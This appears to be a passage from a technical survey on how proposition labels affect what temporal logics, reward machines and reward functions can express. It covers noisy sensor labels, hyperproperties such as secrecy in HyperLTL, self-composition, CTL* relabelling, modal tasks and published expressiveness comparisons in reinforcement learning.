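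*Mostly contracting random maps* (2024) gives a more general form of Lévy's law that also applies when the state is hidden. The probability of R given the observations so far converges to its probability given all observations. If the observations determine whether R holds, the limit is 0 or 1, and p can be an observable label. In the slippery-floor example they don't, and once the robot has crossed cell 2, the probability that it has been safe stays at 0.9 forever.

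### Labels from noisy sensors

Real sensors also make mistakes, but *PlatoLTL* (2026) notes that most work on reinforcement learning with LTL still assumes access to the true labels. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) still use the true labels to determine rewards, but the agent has only a model that guesses labels or other features from its observations. The agent receives the true rewards during training but can act without them afterwards. In this framework, the agent can learn to meet the requirement more often even if observable labels cannot express it.

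The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the reward machine might be in. Unlike the label from Lévy's law, the correct belief does not depend on the policy. It concerns what has already happened, given the agent's observations and actions. The policy's action probabilities depend only on this same information, so they are the same for every hidden trajectory consistent with it, and they cancel out when the belief is calculated.

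Two papers from 2026 define noisy labels differently. For Parac and colleagues, a noisy labelling assigns each proposition a probability at each transition. In their office grid, two of the 108 cells have coffee machines. If the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time and detects coffee, Bayes' rule gives

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

The noisy label is then "coffee: 0.65". In *RM-VLM*, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, makes a definite guess about which propositions hold. The method compares some of these guesses with true labels to estimate how often the model reports each proposition when it holds and when it doesn't. It then updates the belief using these rates and knowledge of the environment. For example, if a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report of "drawer open" should not make the agent believe that it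 has finished the task.

Under either definition, a sensor reading may differ between two runs with the same states and actions, so it counts as a label in the sense used so far only if the trajectory includes it.

Beliefs can also go wrong when the same mistake repeats. Li and colleagues describe a robot that digs for gold and believes a cell has a 0.3 probability of containing it. If the robot treats each dig as an independent chance, its belief that it has found gold rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 after two digs, although digging again in the same cell reveals nothing. In their experiments, agents that updated beliefs this way dug repeatedly in one cell. A network trained to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history avoided the error, but its training data included the machine's true states.

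Parac and colleagues show the same flaw in their own method. If the robot stays at the coffee machine and receives the label "coffee: 0.65" again, its belief that it has been there rises to 0.88, and then to 0.96 after a second repetition. The correct value is still 0.65 if the sensor is repeating its first answer, but above 0.99 if its errors are independent, because the second detection is then real evidence. The update is wrong in both cases because it treats "coffee now" and "coffee a moment ago" as unrelated facts. They report that the error had little effect in their experiments.

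Replacing probabilities with definite labels also has risks. In one of these experiments, the sensors were 80% reliable, and treating a proposition as true when its probability exceeded 0.7 worked well. A threshold of 0.9 rejected every proposition, and the method could not learn a machine.

A belief over machine states is an observable label with memory. If such beliefs count as labels, a one-state machine can compute the rewards in Parac and colleagues' method, since these rewards depend only on the change in belief from one step to the next. The method also relies on one noise-free signal, the termination function, which gives the same information as the label q and so is enough on its own to express the task.

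## Labels that depend on the system or the policy

Labels of the past, clock labels and observable labels differ in how much of a trajectory they can use, but their values depend only on the trajectory. The value of a label of the whole system can also depend on the environment or the policy that produced the trajectory. Only this kind of label can turn a requirement that compares trajectories into a formula about single trajectories.

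### What labels of single trajectories can express

Let a system be any non-empty set of trajectories. Suppose that a labelling λ gives each trajectory τ one trace λ(τ), whatever system τ comes from. Call such a labelling system-independent. A system satisfies a formula φ if the traces of all its trajectories satisfy φ. To see what φ can express, collect the trajectories that it accepts:

R = {τ : λ(τ) satisfies φ}

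The set R does not depend on the system. A system S satisfies φ exactly when all its trajectories are in R, that is, when S ⊆ R. Clarkson and Schneider use the same condition to define when a system satisfies a trace property. Every formula over system-independent labels therefore expresses a trace property, even if the labels depend on the future or no program can compute them. The proof uses only the fact that φ accepts or rejects each trace separately, so it also covers QPTL and every kind of automaton that reads one trace.

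Conversely, the label p from the original argument expresses any trace property R. So with these labels, one-trace languages can express exactly the requirements of the form S ⊆ R. Two conditions identify these requirements without mentioning labels:

- Subsets: if a system meets the requirement, so does every system that has only some of its runs.
- Unions: if each system in a collection meets the requirement, so does the system that has all their runs.

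Requirements of the form S ⊆ R satisfy both conditions. Conversely, suppose a requirement satisfies both, and let R be the set of trajectories that occur in some permitted system. If S ⊆ R, the subset condition permits each single-trajectory system drawn from S, and the union condition then permits S.

### Three systems with a secret

Suppose a run consists of a secret bit and a public output bit, written (secret, output). The requirement is that the output does not depend on the secret.

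| System | Run with secret 0 | Run with secret 1 | Hides the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | yes |
| B | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | no |
| C | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | yes |

Suppose some formula over system-independent labels expressed this requirement. It would accept (0, 0) because that is a run of A, and (1, 1) because that is a run of C. These are B's only runs, so B would also satisfy the formula, even though it leaks the secret.

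We can add a label d, meaning "another run of this system gives a different output". On the run (0, 0), d is false in A, where the other run also outputs 0, and true in B, where the other run outputs 1. The LTL formula "not d" holds on every run of A and C and on no run of B, so it expresses the requirement. Any other labelling that lets an LTL formula express it must also label (0, 0) differently in A and B, or (1, 1) differently in B and C.

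Checking several formulas and combining the results can sometimes avoid such labels, but the number of checks has to grow with the number of possible outputs. In this example, two checks on the whole system are enough, because the requirement is "all runs output 0, or all runs output 1". In general, suppose there are n checks, and the runs they accept form the sets R₁ to Rₙ. Each output o has a pattern, given by which of these sets contain (0, o) and which contain (1, o). There are at most 4ⁿ patterns, so if there are more than 4ⁿ outputs, two outputs o and o′ share a pattern. The system with runs (0, o) and (1, o′) then passes the same checks as the system with runs (0, o) and (1, o), although only the first system leaks. If the output is an infinite sequence of bits, no finite number of checks is enough.

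The example also depends on what a trajectory records. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider use a model of security monitors in which the first event of each execution encodes the program. If trajectories include that event, A and B no longer share a run, d becomes a function of the trajectory, and secrecy becomes a trace property. Similarly, the earlier construction made labels that depend on the past memoryless by putting the history into the state.

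### Comparing runs with HyperLTL

HyperLTL can express secrecy with labels of the current state. In the semantics that Finkbeiner gives, the traces that a formula's quantifiers choose advance together, one step at a time. If "output" means that the output bit is 1, the requirement is

∀π ∀π′ G(output in π if and only if output in π′).

In A, all choices of π and π′ agree. In B, choosing (0, 0) for π and (1, 1) for π′ makes the formula false. Both systems have the same labels, but the quantifiers range over different runs. The formula also contains the definition of d, since d is true on π exactly when some π′ has a different output.

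The separation between LTL and HyperLTL therefore holds for every class of system-independent labellings that includes "output", regardless of how much memory or computing power the other labels require or whether they depend on the future.

The branching-time logic CTL\* also has quantifiers over runs. "A φ" means that φ holds on all paths from the current state, and "E φ" means that it holds on at least one. But Clarkson and colleagues show that these quantifiers cannot compare two paths. In "A A φ", the second quantifier introduces a new path, and φ can no longer refer to the first one.

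HyperLTL can also express more permissive versions of secrecy, such as one that requires equal outputs only from runs with equal public inputs. A password checker still violates this version, because it has to reveal whether the password is correct. Clarkson and colleagues therefore require outputs to match only if it is also true that the password is correct in both runs or in neither. Readers can see from the formula which leak it permits, but they couldn't see this from a label that means "the system is secure enough".

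Generalised non-interference, mentioned earlier, allows the output to vary for reasons unrelated to the secret:

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ G((secret in π″ if and only if secret in π) and (output in π″ if and only if output in π′))

Let U be the system with all four possible runs. U meets this requirement because every secret occurs with every output. B violates it because combining the secret of (0, 0) with the output of (1, 1) gives (0, 1), which is not a run of B. Since all of B's runs are also runs of U, the requirement fails the subset condition. The stricter requirement that all outputs be equal fails the union condition instead, since A and C meet it but their union, U, does not.

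Programmers often start with a specification that leaves choices open and then settle them one at a time, which removes runs. This preserves every trace property, but it can destroy secrecy because the subset condition fails. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs don't depend on the secret. If a programmer then makes the system always output the secret bit, it leaks the secret in every run.

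HyperLTL is also limited, because all its quantifiers must come at the start of a formula. Clarkson and colleagues give a requirement it cannot express, in which a program makes two free choices and an observer may learn the outcome of the first but not of the second. The formula has to quantify over runs again after the first choice, which HyperCTL\*, an extension of HyperLTL, allows. Finkbeiner cites work showing that HyperLTL and a common temporal logic of knowledge can each express requirements the other cannot, although Clarkson and colleagues had earlier stated that HyperLTL includes that logic. Adding hidden propositions to HyperLTL is enough to include it.

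Even with arbitrary system-independent labels, HyperLTL can express almost none of the hyperproperties of the corridor. There are as many such labellings as there are sets of trajectories, and only countably many formulas, so there are no more pairs of a labelling and a formula than there are sets of trajectories. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of trajectories, so there are more hyperproperties than pairs.

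### Treating several runs as one

Self-composition keeps the same labels but changes what counts as a run. The composed system S × S has one run for every pair of runs of S, and secrecy becomes the trace property "the two outputs always agree". *Secure information flow by self-composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2011) developed a version for programs, which runs a program and then a copy of it with renamed variables. If the public variables of the program and its copy are equal at the start, they must also be equal at the end.

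The label "the outputs agree" depends only on the pair, so it is system-independent. The earlier contradiction does not arise because B × B contains the pair of (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is in neither A × A nor C × C.

The method extends to n copies. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues state in *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2019) that a system satisfies a HyperLTL formula with n universal quantifiers exactly when its n-fold composition satisfies a corresponding LTL formula. Checking such HyperLTL formulas is in the same complexity class as checking LTL formulas.

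Some requirements need more than two copies. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them, even across different runs. A violation may involve k runs, so the check needs k copies. If the requirement has to hold for every k at once, no fixed number of copies is enough.

This method cannot express generalised non-interference either, but for a different reason. If a formula about k-tuples of runs expressed it, with labels that depend only on the tuple, then every k-tuple of runs of U would satisfy the formula. Every k-tuple of runs of B is also a k-tuple of runs of U, so B would satisfy the formula too.

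Coenen and colleagues handle "there exists a run π″" with the kind of game described earlier, in which one player builds π″ in response to the other runs. If that player has a winning strategy, adding it to the composed system leaves a formula with only universal quantifiers. The strategy may differ between systems, so the dependence on the system is now in the proof that the system meets the requirement.

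### Recomputing a label for each system

The usual algorithm for CTL\* does use labels that depend on the system. Suppose there is a reset button in cell 1 of the corridor, where the robot starts, and the requirement is that the robot can always get back to it. In CTL\*, this is A G E F reset. Consider two buildings with a gate between cells 1 and 2 that always lets the robot through to the right:

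- The sticky gate sometimes lets the robot back through to the left and sometimes leaves it in cell 2.
- The one-way gate never lets it back.

The requirement holds in the building with the sticky gate, where the button can be reached from every cell, but not in the building with the one-way gate. Every run possible with the one-way gate is also possible with the sticky one, so the requirement fails the subset condition, and no LTL formula over system-independent labels can express it.

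*Reactive Synthesis* (2018) describes the classical algorithm, which works from the inside of the formula outwards:

1. Find a part that begins with A or E and contains no other such part. Here it is E F reset.
2. Use an LTL model checker to find the states where this part holds.
3. Add a new proposition r that is true in exactly these states.
4. Replace the part with r, which gives A G r, and continue with the next part.

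The label r is true in all four cells with the sticky gate, but only in cells 0 and 1 with the one-way gate. The run on which the robot always goes right is the same in both buildings, but it satisfies G r only with the sticky gate. In each building r depends only on the current cell, so a label can be memoryless in every system and still depend on the system.

*Satisfiability and Model Checking of CTL\* with Graded Path Modalities* (2014) proves by induction that a path satisfies the original formula in a system exactly when it satisfies the LTL version in the relabelled system. The theorem allows a different relabelling for each system. The method also works for other logics, including the one in *Robust Computation Tree Logic*. *Model Checking Linear Temporal Logic with Standpoint Modalities* (2025) uses new propositions in the same way for parts of a formula that concern an agent's standpoint.

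A single computation can relabel infinitely many systems. *CTL\* Model Checking on Infinite Families of Finite-State Labeled Transition Systems* (2026) describes a family of systems by a grammar and "recolours" the grammar with each part of the formula, so that the recoloured grammar generates systems with the right labels.

### Taint labels

Security tools often approximate secrecy with taint labels, which mark a value as secret if the program used a secret to compute it. Vassena, Russo and colleagues describe systems that attach such labels to all data and track them while the program runs. The requirement "no tainted value reaches a public output" applies to each run separately.

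If a trajectory records the instructions that the program executes, and taint depends only on these, the taint label is system-independent. The requirement is then a trace property, so it cannot coincide with secrecy. Writing the three systems as programs shows where the two differ:

- A: if the secret is 0, output 0; otherwise output 0.
- B: if the secret is 0, output 0; otherwise output 1.
- C: if the secret is 0, output 1; otherwise output 1.

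A and B execute the same instructions when the secret is 0, and B and C do when it is 1, so no rule based only on the executed instructions can classify all three programs correctly. A tool that tracks only copying and arithmetic accepts all three because they output constants, so it misses B's leak. A tool that also taints everything inside a test on a secret rejects all three, although A and C leak nothing.

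Security type systems take the cautious option but check the program's text before it runs. Snelting and Wasserrab (2008), in *A Correctness Proof for the Volpano/Smith Security Typing System*, give a machine-checked proof that, in a simple language without threads, any two runs of a program that passes the type check end with the same public values if they start with the same public values. A program can have this property and still fail the check. A does, because it sets a public output inside a test on the secret.

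Boudol (2009), in *Secure Information Flow as a Safety Property*, argues for changing the requirement itself, so that a program makes a security error whenever it puts a value computed from confidential information in a public location. Boudol shows that, for a simple language, this requirement is strictly stronger than non-interference. It is a reasonable requirement, but it differs from secrecy, so adopting it does not show that taint labels can express secrecy.

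In *Reasoning about Quality in Hyperproperties*, Graepler, Monmege and Talbot (2025) note that real systems often fail strict security requirements already. A stricter requirement also makes this problem worse. Their paper replaces true and false with values between 0 and 1, so that a small difference between public outputs can count as a small violation.

### Tasks about what remains possible

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when a task concerns what the agent could do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call such tasks modal. Their example, "you should always be able to return to the start state", does not require the agent ever to return.

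An ordinary reward depends on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate define a modal reward that may also depend, in any way, on the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same order as the modal reward. Fixing the transition function gives this ordinary reward, because the modal reward then depends only on the state and the action. They add that no single ordinary reward does this in all environments unless the modal reward is "vacuous", but this is true by definition, since they call a modal reward vacuous exactly when such an ordinary reward exists.

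The two buildings show that the example task is not vacuous. Let the modal reward be −1 at every step where the robot is in a cell from which it cannot return to cell 1, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| Policy | Sticky gate | One-way gate |
|---|---|---|
| always left | 0 | 0 |
| always right | 0 | −9 |

Each policy produces the same run in both buildings. A reward that depends only on the run therefore gives each policy the same return in both, so it can't make the policies tie in one building and differ in the other. The same is true of reward machines with any labels that don't depend on the system, so memory does not help. With the label r, a one-state machine is enough, because it can give −1 whenever r is false.

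Skalse and Abate do not think a separate reward for each environment solves the problem. For the example task, the designer would have to list every state from which the start is reachable. This would be laborious and require detailed knowledge of the environment, but much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for unknown environments.

They also explain that a designer might want a modal task because an agent may train in a simulation that underestimates some risks. The task "never enter a state from which an unsafe state is quickly reachable" leaves a margin for error that "never enter an unsafe state" does not.

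### Labels that change while the agent learns

The label r depends on the environment but not on the policy. In a given building, it is an ordinary label of the current cell. The robot's estimate of r may improve as it explores, but the correct value for each cell stays the same throughout training.

The label d can also depend on the policy. Suppose the environment chooses the secret bit by a fair coin toss and the agent chooses the output. A, B and C are now three policies in one environment. A label that depends only on the environment and the run must be the same for (0, 0) under A and B, so the earlier proof applies, and no LTL formula over such labels expresses secrecy.

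The same is true of rewards. Let w(s, o) be the expected reward for secret s and output o, and let D be the policy that always outputs the opposite of the secret. The expected rewards are:

- A: ½ w(0, 0) + ½ w(1, 0)
- B: ½ w(0, 0) + ½ w(1, 1)
- C: ½ w(0, 1) + ½ w(1, 1)
- D: ½ w(0, 1) + ½ w(1, 0)

The rewards of A and C add up to the same total as those of B and D, so no choice of w can rank both policies that hide the secret (A and C) above both that leak it (B and D). A reward of 1 whenever d is false ranks them correctly, since A and C get 1 while B and D get 0.

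This reward is hard to learn from, however. Suppose the agent has learned policy A but outputs 1 in one run out of a thousand to explore. Because another run now gives a different output, d is true on (0, 0), and the reward for that run drops from 1 to 0 although the run itself hasn't changed. If the agent stored the run earlier with a reward of 1 and reuses it for training, it learns from an outdated reward. Every policy that sometimes outputs 0 and sometimes outputs 1 gets a reward of 0, so the agent can't tell from small changes to such a policy which direction is better. The conditional-probability label from Lévy's law also depends on the policy, so it can also go out of date during training.

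A label may even have no consistent value if the policy can read it. Suppose the agent copies the secret when d is false and always outputs 0 when d is true. If d is false, the outputs differ between runs, so d should be true. If d is true, all outputs are 0, so d should be false. A label that depends only on the environment and the run cannot cause this problem, because changing the policy does not change the label's definition.

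*HypRL* (2025) trains agents on HyperLTL requirements using labels that depend only on the current state, and the formula compares several finite traces. When the policy changes, the agent has to collect new traces, but the labels of the old ones remain correct. A finite sample can show that two runs have different outputs, but it cannot rule out a different output in a run outside the sample.

### Do these labels hide the requirement?

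One can defend system-dependent labels as a form of compilation. The designer writes the requirement once, as A G E F reset, and a program computes the label r for each system as an intermediate result, like a compiler's machine code. The designer loses nothing this way, because the formula determines r in every finite system and the induction proof guarantees the right answer.

This defence works for model checking, but it does not show that LTL is as expressive as CTL\* or HyperLTL. The formula G r expresses the reset requirement only when combined with the definition of r, which uses the CTL\* quantifier E. Likewise, "not d" needs a definition that compares two runs. If LTL formulas may use every label that a CTL\* formula can define, the combined language is CTL\*. A comparison that counts only the LTL part leaves out the operators that distinguish the languages.

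Skalse and Abate's objection applies when nobody has written down such a definition. Suppose a designer knows that the gate is sticky and lists by hand all four cells, since the robot can reach the reset button from each of them. If someone then installs a one-way gate, the list still contains cells 2 and 3, and a robot trapped there receives no penalty. If the designer had written E F reset instead, the algorithm could compute the correct list for the new gate.

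## Published comparisons in reinforcement learning and the labels they assume

Researchers who compare specification languages for reinforcement learning seldom discuss labels in their theorems, but they must define them, usually near the start of the paper. Whether a published difference between two languages holds more widely depends on that definition.

### What a label can depend on

In most papers, a label depends on the current state or the current transition. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), it depends on the current state. The paper's grid world has labels for red, green, blue, triangle and circle. One task is to reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that is not a triangle. A classifier learns the labels from a fixed set of labelled trajectories. The agent receives a task only after that, and the task can be any reward machine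 over the five labels. This order excludes the label p, "the requirement is met", because nobody knows the requirement when the classifier learns the labels.

Parac and colleagues require labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because the reward only has to follow from the trace and the current state together. If the task is to reach one particular cell, the current state determines the reward and no labels are needed.

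A stricter condition appears in work on agents that observe only part of the state. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) let a label depend on an observation, an action and the next observation. They use a definition from earlier work on reward machines, under which a machine is "perfect" for a labelling if its state, the current observation and the action predict the next observation and the reward as well as the whole history does.

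This definition rules out the trick from earlier sections of moving memory from the machine into the labels. Suppose a label holds when the robot enters the office after a visit to the coffee machine. A one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 for this label is right at every step. It is still not perfect, because in cell 2 a move to the right gives a reward of 1 at the end of the coffee run and 0 at the end of the empty run, and the machine is in the same state both times. A perfect machine needs different states for any two histories that end in the same observation but lead to different predictions, whatever history its labels encode. The number of states in a perfect machine is therefore a fair measure of the memory a task needs, which is not true of reward machines in general.

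### Labels from a vision-language model

In *RM-VLM*, a large language model, not the designer, proposes one list of propositions from the descriptions of all the tasks and then writes a machine for each task. A vision-language model determines where the propositions hold in images of the environment. The labels therefore come after the requirements, as in the argument that makes all languages equal. However, the paper defines a labelling as a function of a single image, which excludes p.

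The procedure is looser than the definition. For each recorded episode and each proposition, the vision-language model identifies the steps at which the proposition holds. A model that receives a whole episode can use earlier and later images to label a step. If the language model proposed "the robot has already been to the coffee machine", the answers could well be correct, but the label would then store history that the state machine is supposed to store. When the agent learns by acting, however, a classifier trained on these answers labels one image at a time, so it would get this label wrong unless the image showed some trace of the visit.

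*RM-VLM* gives a practical reason for judging images one at a time. Vision-language models that score a sequence of images may rate an image higher merely because it comes later. If a reward machine tracks the history, the model doesn't have to judge progress from the order of the images.

The paper contrasts its approach with ARM-FM, which also uses foundation models but implements the labelling function from the environment's source code. Such labels are harder to restrict because, if the simulator stores a variable that means "task complete", a label can copy it.

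### A comparison of 17 formalisms

Subramani and colleagues published the broadest comparison, resolving how all 289 ordered pairs of 17 formalisms compare. They judge each formalism by the orderings of policies it can express. They assume that environments are finite and that policies depend only on the current state, and they let the designer choose a new objective for each environment.

The LTL propositions are the corridor's eight possible transitions, such as "from 2, right, to 3". Each is true at exactly the steps where the robot makes that move. Reward machines read the transitions directly, without a labelling.

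This choice prevents the collapse because p is not a transition. Each environment has finitely many propositions and therefore countably many LTL formulas, so LTL can induce only countably many orderings. Ordinary rewards can induce uncountably many, even with one state and three actions. If actions A, B and C give rewards of 1, x and 0, with x between 0 and 1, then always choosing B ties with choosing A with probability x and C otherwise. Each value of x therefore gives a different ordering.

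Despite this choice, the paper's results about LTL and reward machines hold for all memoryless labels in a finite environment. Every label of the current state or transition is an "or" of transitions, so the results extend to it by the closure condition for restricted labels. For example, "the robot is in cell 0" means "from 0, left, to 0" or "from 0, right, to 1".

Choosing the objective separately for each environment has a similar effect on labels that depend on the environment. Once the building is fixed, the label for "the robot can still get back to the reset button" depends only on the robot's cell, so modal tasks count as expressible here. This freedom matters for ordinary tasks too. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments with the same states and actions, even though no single reward function works in all of them.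 The designer must then know which environment the agent will be in.

### A return that encodes the whole trajectory

The collapse recurs in formalisms that include an arbitrary function. In "inner nonlinear Markov rewards", the agent collects ordinary discounted rewards, and the designer applies a function f to their total, called the return, then ranks policies by the expected value of f. Another formalism ranks policies by the expected value of any function of the trajectory. Subramani and colleagues prove that the two are equally expressive, even though the return is only one number and the second formalism can use the whole trajectory.

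They do this by choosing rewards that give every trajectory a different return. If there are n transitions, let their rewards be 0, 1, …, n − 1, and let γ be below 1/n. Suppose that two trajectories first differ at step t:

- At step t, their discounted rewards differ by at least γᵗ.
- After step t, they can differ by at most (n − 1)(γ + γ² + …) times γᵗ, which is (n − 1)γ/(1 − γ) times γᵗ.
- For γ < 1/n, the factor (n − 1)γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so later rewards can't cancel the first difference.

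The return works like a number with one digit per step. In the corridor, two digits are enough, because the starting cell and the moves determine everything else. Pay 1 for left and 0 for right, and let γ = 0.1. If the robot keeps pushing right once it is in the office, the returns are:

| Trajectory | Moves | Return |
|---|---|---|
| coffee run | left, right, right, right, … | 1.000… |
| empty run | right, left, right, right, … | 0.100… |
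| shuttle between cells 0 and 1 | left, right, left, right, … | 1.010… |

To express "coffee, then office", the designer sets f(1.000…) = 1, f(0.100…) = 0, f(1.010…) = 0, and so on for every other return. Any other function of the trajectory can be expressed the same way. With the label p, the labelling determines whether the requirement is met, and the formula only checks p. Here the rewards are the same for every task, so f alone specifies the requirement.

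A similar result holds in "outer multi-objective" reinforcement learning, where the designer uses several reward functions and applies an arbitrary function to the list of expected returns. Suppose the designer has one reward function for each transition, which gives 1 for that transition and 0 for every other. The expected returns measure how often a policy makes each transition, with later steps counting less. Subramani and colleagues prove that, for policies that depend only on the current state, these numbers determine the probability of every finite history. The outer function can therefore give any score to any distribution over runs.

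This second equivalence fails when policies can depend on the past. Suppose there is one state and two actions. One policy chooses its action by coin toss at every step, and another tosses the coin once and repeats the resulting action forever. On average, the two policies make each transition equally often. But under a reward machine that rewards every change of action, only the first policy receives any reward. Subramani and colleagues point out that, for such policies, rankings based on these frequencies therefore cannot express everything that reward machines can, even though these rankings are near the top of their hierarchy. Their negative results all hold for such policies too.

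### Restrictions on the outer function

Subramani and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of such proofs, writing that virtually any formal definition of an informal concept can be "gamed". They suggest repeating the comparison under extra restrictions: limited numerical precision, a cap on the number of reward functions, and outer functions that are continuous, monotonic or computable.

These restrictions differ greatly in strength, and limited precision is a severe one. With ten states and four actions, there are 400 combinations of state, action and next state, so the construction needs γ below 1/400. A standard 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits, enough to encode about six steps.

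With the returns above, f(return) can express every continuous function of trajectories even if f must be continuous. A function of trajectories is continuous if a long enough initial part of a trajectory determines its value to any desired accuracy. A continuous f is enough because trajectories and their returns determine each other continuously, and any continuous function on the set of returns extends to a continuous function on all real numbers. For example, f can decide whether the robot goes left a prime number of times in its first hundred moves, but not F office, because an office visit may come arbitrarily late. Requiring f to be computable has much the same effect, since a program that computes f can read only finitely many digits of the return before it outputs a digit of its own.

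If f must be strictly increasing, it preserves the ranking of single trajectories by return and can change only how the designer weighs a gamble against a certain outcome.

The paper had already fixed the labels, so none of the proposed restrictions concerns them. A comparison that let designers choose their labels would need a restriction on labels too.

### The negative results with richer labels

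Most of the paper's negative results depend on one small environment and one ordering of policies. For each example, the table shows which labels a reward can use without invalidating the example. A reward "uses" a label if the reward's value may depend on that label.

| Result | Still holds with | Fails with |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward machines cannot rank one policy above others that approach it and all tie | finitely many labels of the past | a label about the unbounded future |
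| LTL cannot strictly rank three policies that each produce a single run | all labels, even policy-dependent ones | – |
| Average reward cannot distinguish policies that differ only early on | memoryless labels | one remembered bit |
| A function of one expected return cannot require that a policy try all three actions | memoryless labels | memory of which actions have occurred |
| Functions of trajectories cannot express a probability threshold | all labels that do not depend on the policy | policy-dependent labels |
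| Expected returns cannot distinguish policies that differ only in states they never reach | all labels that do not depend on the policy | policy-dependent labels |
| No real-valued score can rank policies by one probability and break ties by another | all labels, even policy-dependent ones | – |
| Ordinary rewards cannot express the XOR task, described below | memoryless labels | memory of the previous action |

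**Reward machines and jumps.** The first result is the argument about ε in the corridor, where the policies with positive ε all tie and differ from the one with ε = 0. In Subramani and colleagues' version, an agent can stay in its first state or leave for good. The proof needs the rewards to be bounded, and they are because the environment and the machine are finite. With finitely many labels of the past, a finite machine still has only finitely many different rewards, so they remain bounded. With infinitely many labels, the bound can fail. Suppose that, for every k, one label means "the robot has just entered the office for the first time, at step k" and earns a reward of γ⁻ᵏ. Discounting turns this reward into exactly 1, so the expected return is the probability of F office, which jumps at ε = 0.

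**LTL and three policies.** A policy that can produce only one run satisfies a formula with probability 0 or 1, whatever the labels mean, so a formula could rank three such policies strictly only if a label were random. For example, the formula p would rank them strictly if p held at step 0 with probability 1, ½ and 0 under the three policies. A vision-language model that samples its answers could produce such labels, but its random choices would then have to count as part of the environment, which would no longer be deterministic.

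**Average reward and early events.** In the example for average reward, two policies take different routes to the same final state and stay there. The average depends only on the final state, so the policies tie. A label that stays true once the agent has taken the upper route separates them, because the reward can be 1 whenever the label is true.

More memory lets average reward reproduce every LTL ordering. A deterministic automaton for the formula runs alongside the environment, and the memory records which transitions the combined process has made. This record is finite because the environment and the automaton are finite. With probability 1, the process eventually settles in a group of states and makes every possible transition within it. From then on, the states reachable from the current state through recorded transitions are exactly those the process will visit infinitely often. If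 the reward is 1 when these states form an accepting set and 0 otherwise, the average is 1 on runs that satisfy the formula and 0 on the others.

With unlimited memory, average reward can also reproduce a discounted reward using one label. The rewards are first scaled so that the discounted total lies between 0 and 1. Each step adds the discounted total so far to a running sum, and the label holds whenever the sum reaches or passes a whole number. The fraction of steps with the label then converges to the discounted total for the whole run.

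**Trying every action.** Suppose there is one state with three actions, and the designer wants all policies that use all three to rank equally, and higher than any policy that leaves one out. The LTL formula F a and F b and F c expresses this. Subramani and colleagues prove that no function of a single expected return can express it when each action has a fixed reward. The expected return is then a weighted average of the three rewards, and some policy that uses all three actions has the same average as one that leaves an action out. But if the reward can depend on past actions, it can be 1 at every step after all three have occurred. The expected return is then positive exactly for the policies that use all three, so the function only has to test whether the return is above zero.

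**Probability thresholds.** Suppose an agent chooses A with probability x and B otherwise, and the designer wants x to be at least ½ but doesn't care how far above ½ it is. A function that gives A the value a and B the value b ranks policies by xa + (1 − x)b, which is linear in x and so can't be flat above ½ and lower below it. Labelling the past or the future doesn't change this, since a function of a labelled trajectory is still a function of the trajectory. The label "the policy chooses A with probability at least ½" would solve the problem, but it depends on the policy. The same argument and remedy apply to rewards that favour deterministic policies, one of the paper's "regularised" objectives.

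The threshold also conflicts with the independence axiom, a standard axiom of decision theory, which implies that if A is better than B, then A is also better than an even chance of A or B. Here the designer prefers A to B but is indifferent between A and the even chance. Subramani and colleagues ask how much designers gain from formalisms that go beyond functions of trajectories. In environments with finitely many trajectories, any ordering of distributions over trajectories that functions of trajectories can't express violates independence or another axiom, continuity.

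Suppose a designer prefers policies with a higher probability x of action A in the first state, and breaks ties by the probability y of action B in the second. A real-valued score would need a separate interval for each x, running from the score for y = 0 to the score for y = 1. These intervals can't overlap, so each would contain a different rational number. But there are more values of x than rational numbers, so no such score exists. Adding labels doesn't help, because the argument already allows the score to be any function of the policy. Reward machines with unrestricted labels can match every real-valued score, but they still can't express this ordering.

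### The XOR task

The best-known task that ordinary rewards cannot express comes from Abel and colleagues. It has two states and two actions, A and B, and the acceptable policies choose A in one state and B in the other. The task is named after "exclusive or".

Subramani and colleagues use a version in which the agent starts in either state with equal probability and every action leads to the other state. AB is the policy that chooses A in the first state and B in the second. Every policy spends half its time in each state, so the values of AB and BA add up to the same total as those of AA and BB, as with the policies that hide a secret. AB and BA therefore can't both be better than AA and BB.

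Skalse and Abate characterise exactly which sets of policies can be optimal for an ordinary reward. Each state must have a list of allowed actions, and the set must contain every policy that uses only allowed actions, and no others. If the set includes AB and BA, both actions must be allowed in both states, so the set must also include AA and BB.

Letting the acceptable policies differ slightly in value does not make the XOR task expressible, because the sum rules out this relaxed version too. Abel and colleagues show that the relaxation does make some other sets of policies expressible. For instance, if every policy except BB is acceptable, giving B a lower reward than A in both states is enough.

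The problem disappears if the reward can depend on the previous action. If the reward is 1 whenever the current action differs from the previous one, AB and BA get γ/(1 − γ), while AA and BB get 0. Subramani and colleagues obtain the same values from a reward machine that remembers the last action. They also give an LTL formula, "A implies next B, and B implies next A". Abel and colleagues exclude rewards that depend on the history, partly because the number of histories grows so fast with their length. This growth is a good reason not to learn a separate reward for every history, but this task needs only the previous action.

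*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes, alongside the XOR task, an example in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. If only one of the policies is acceptable, no reward can express the task, even with memory, because both policies produce the same runs. Labels of the past or the future are also the same for both, so only a label that depends on the policy itself can distinguish them.

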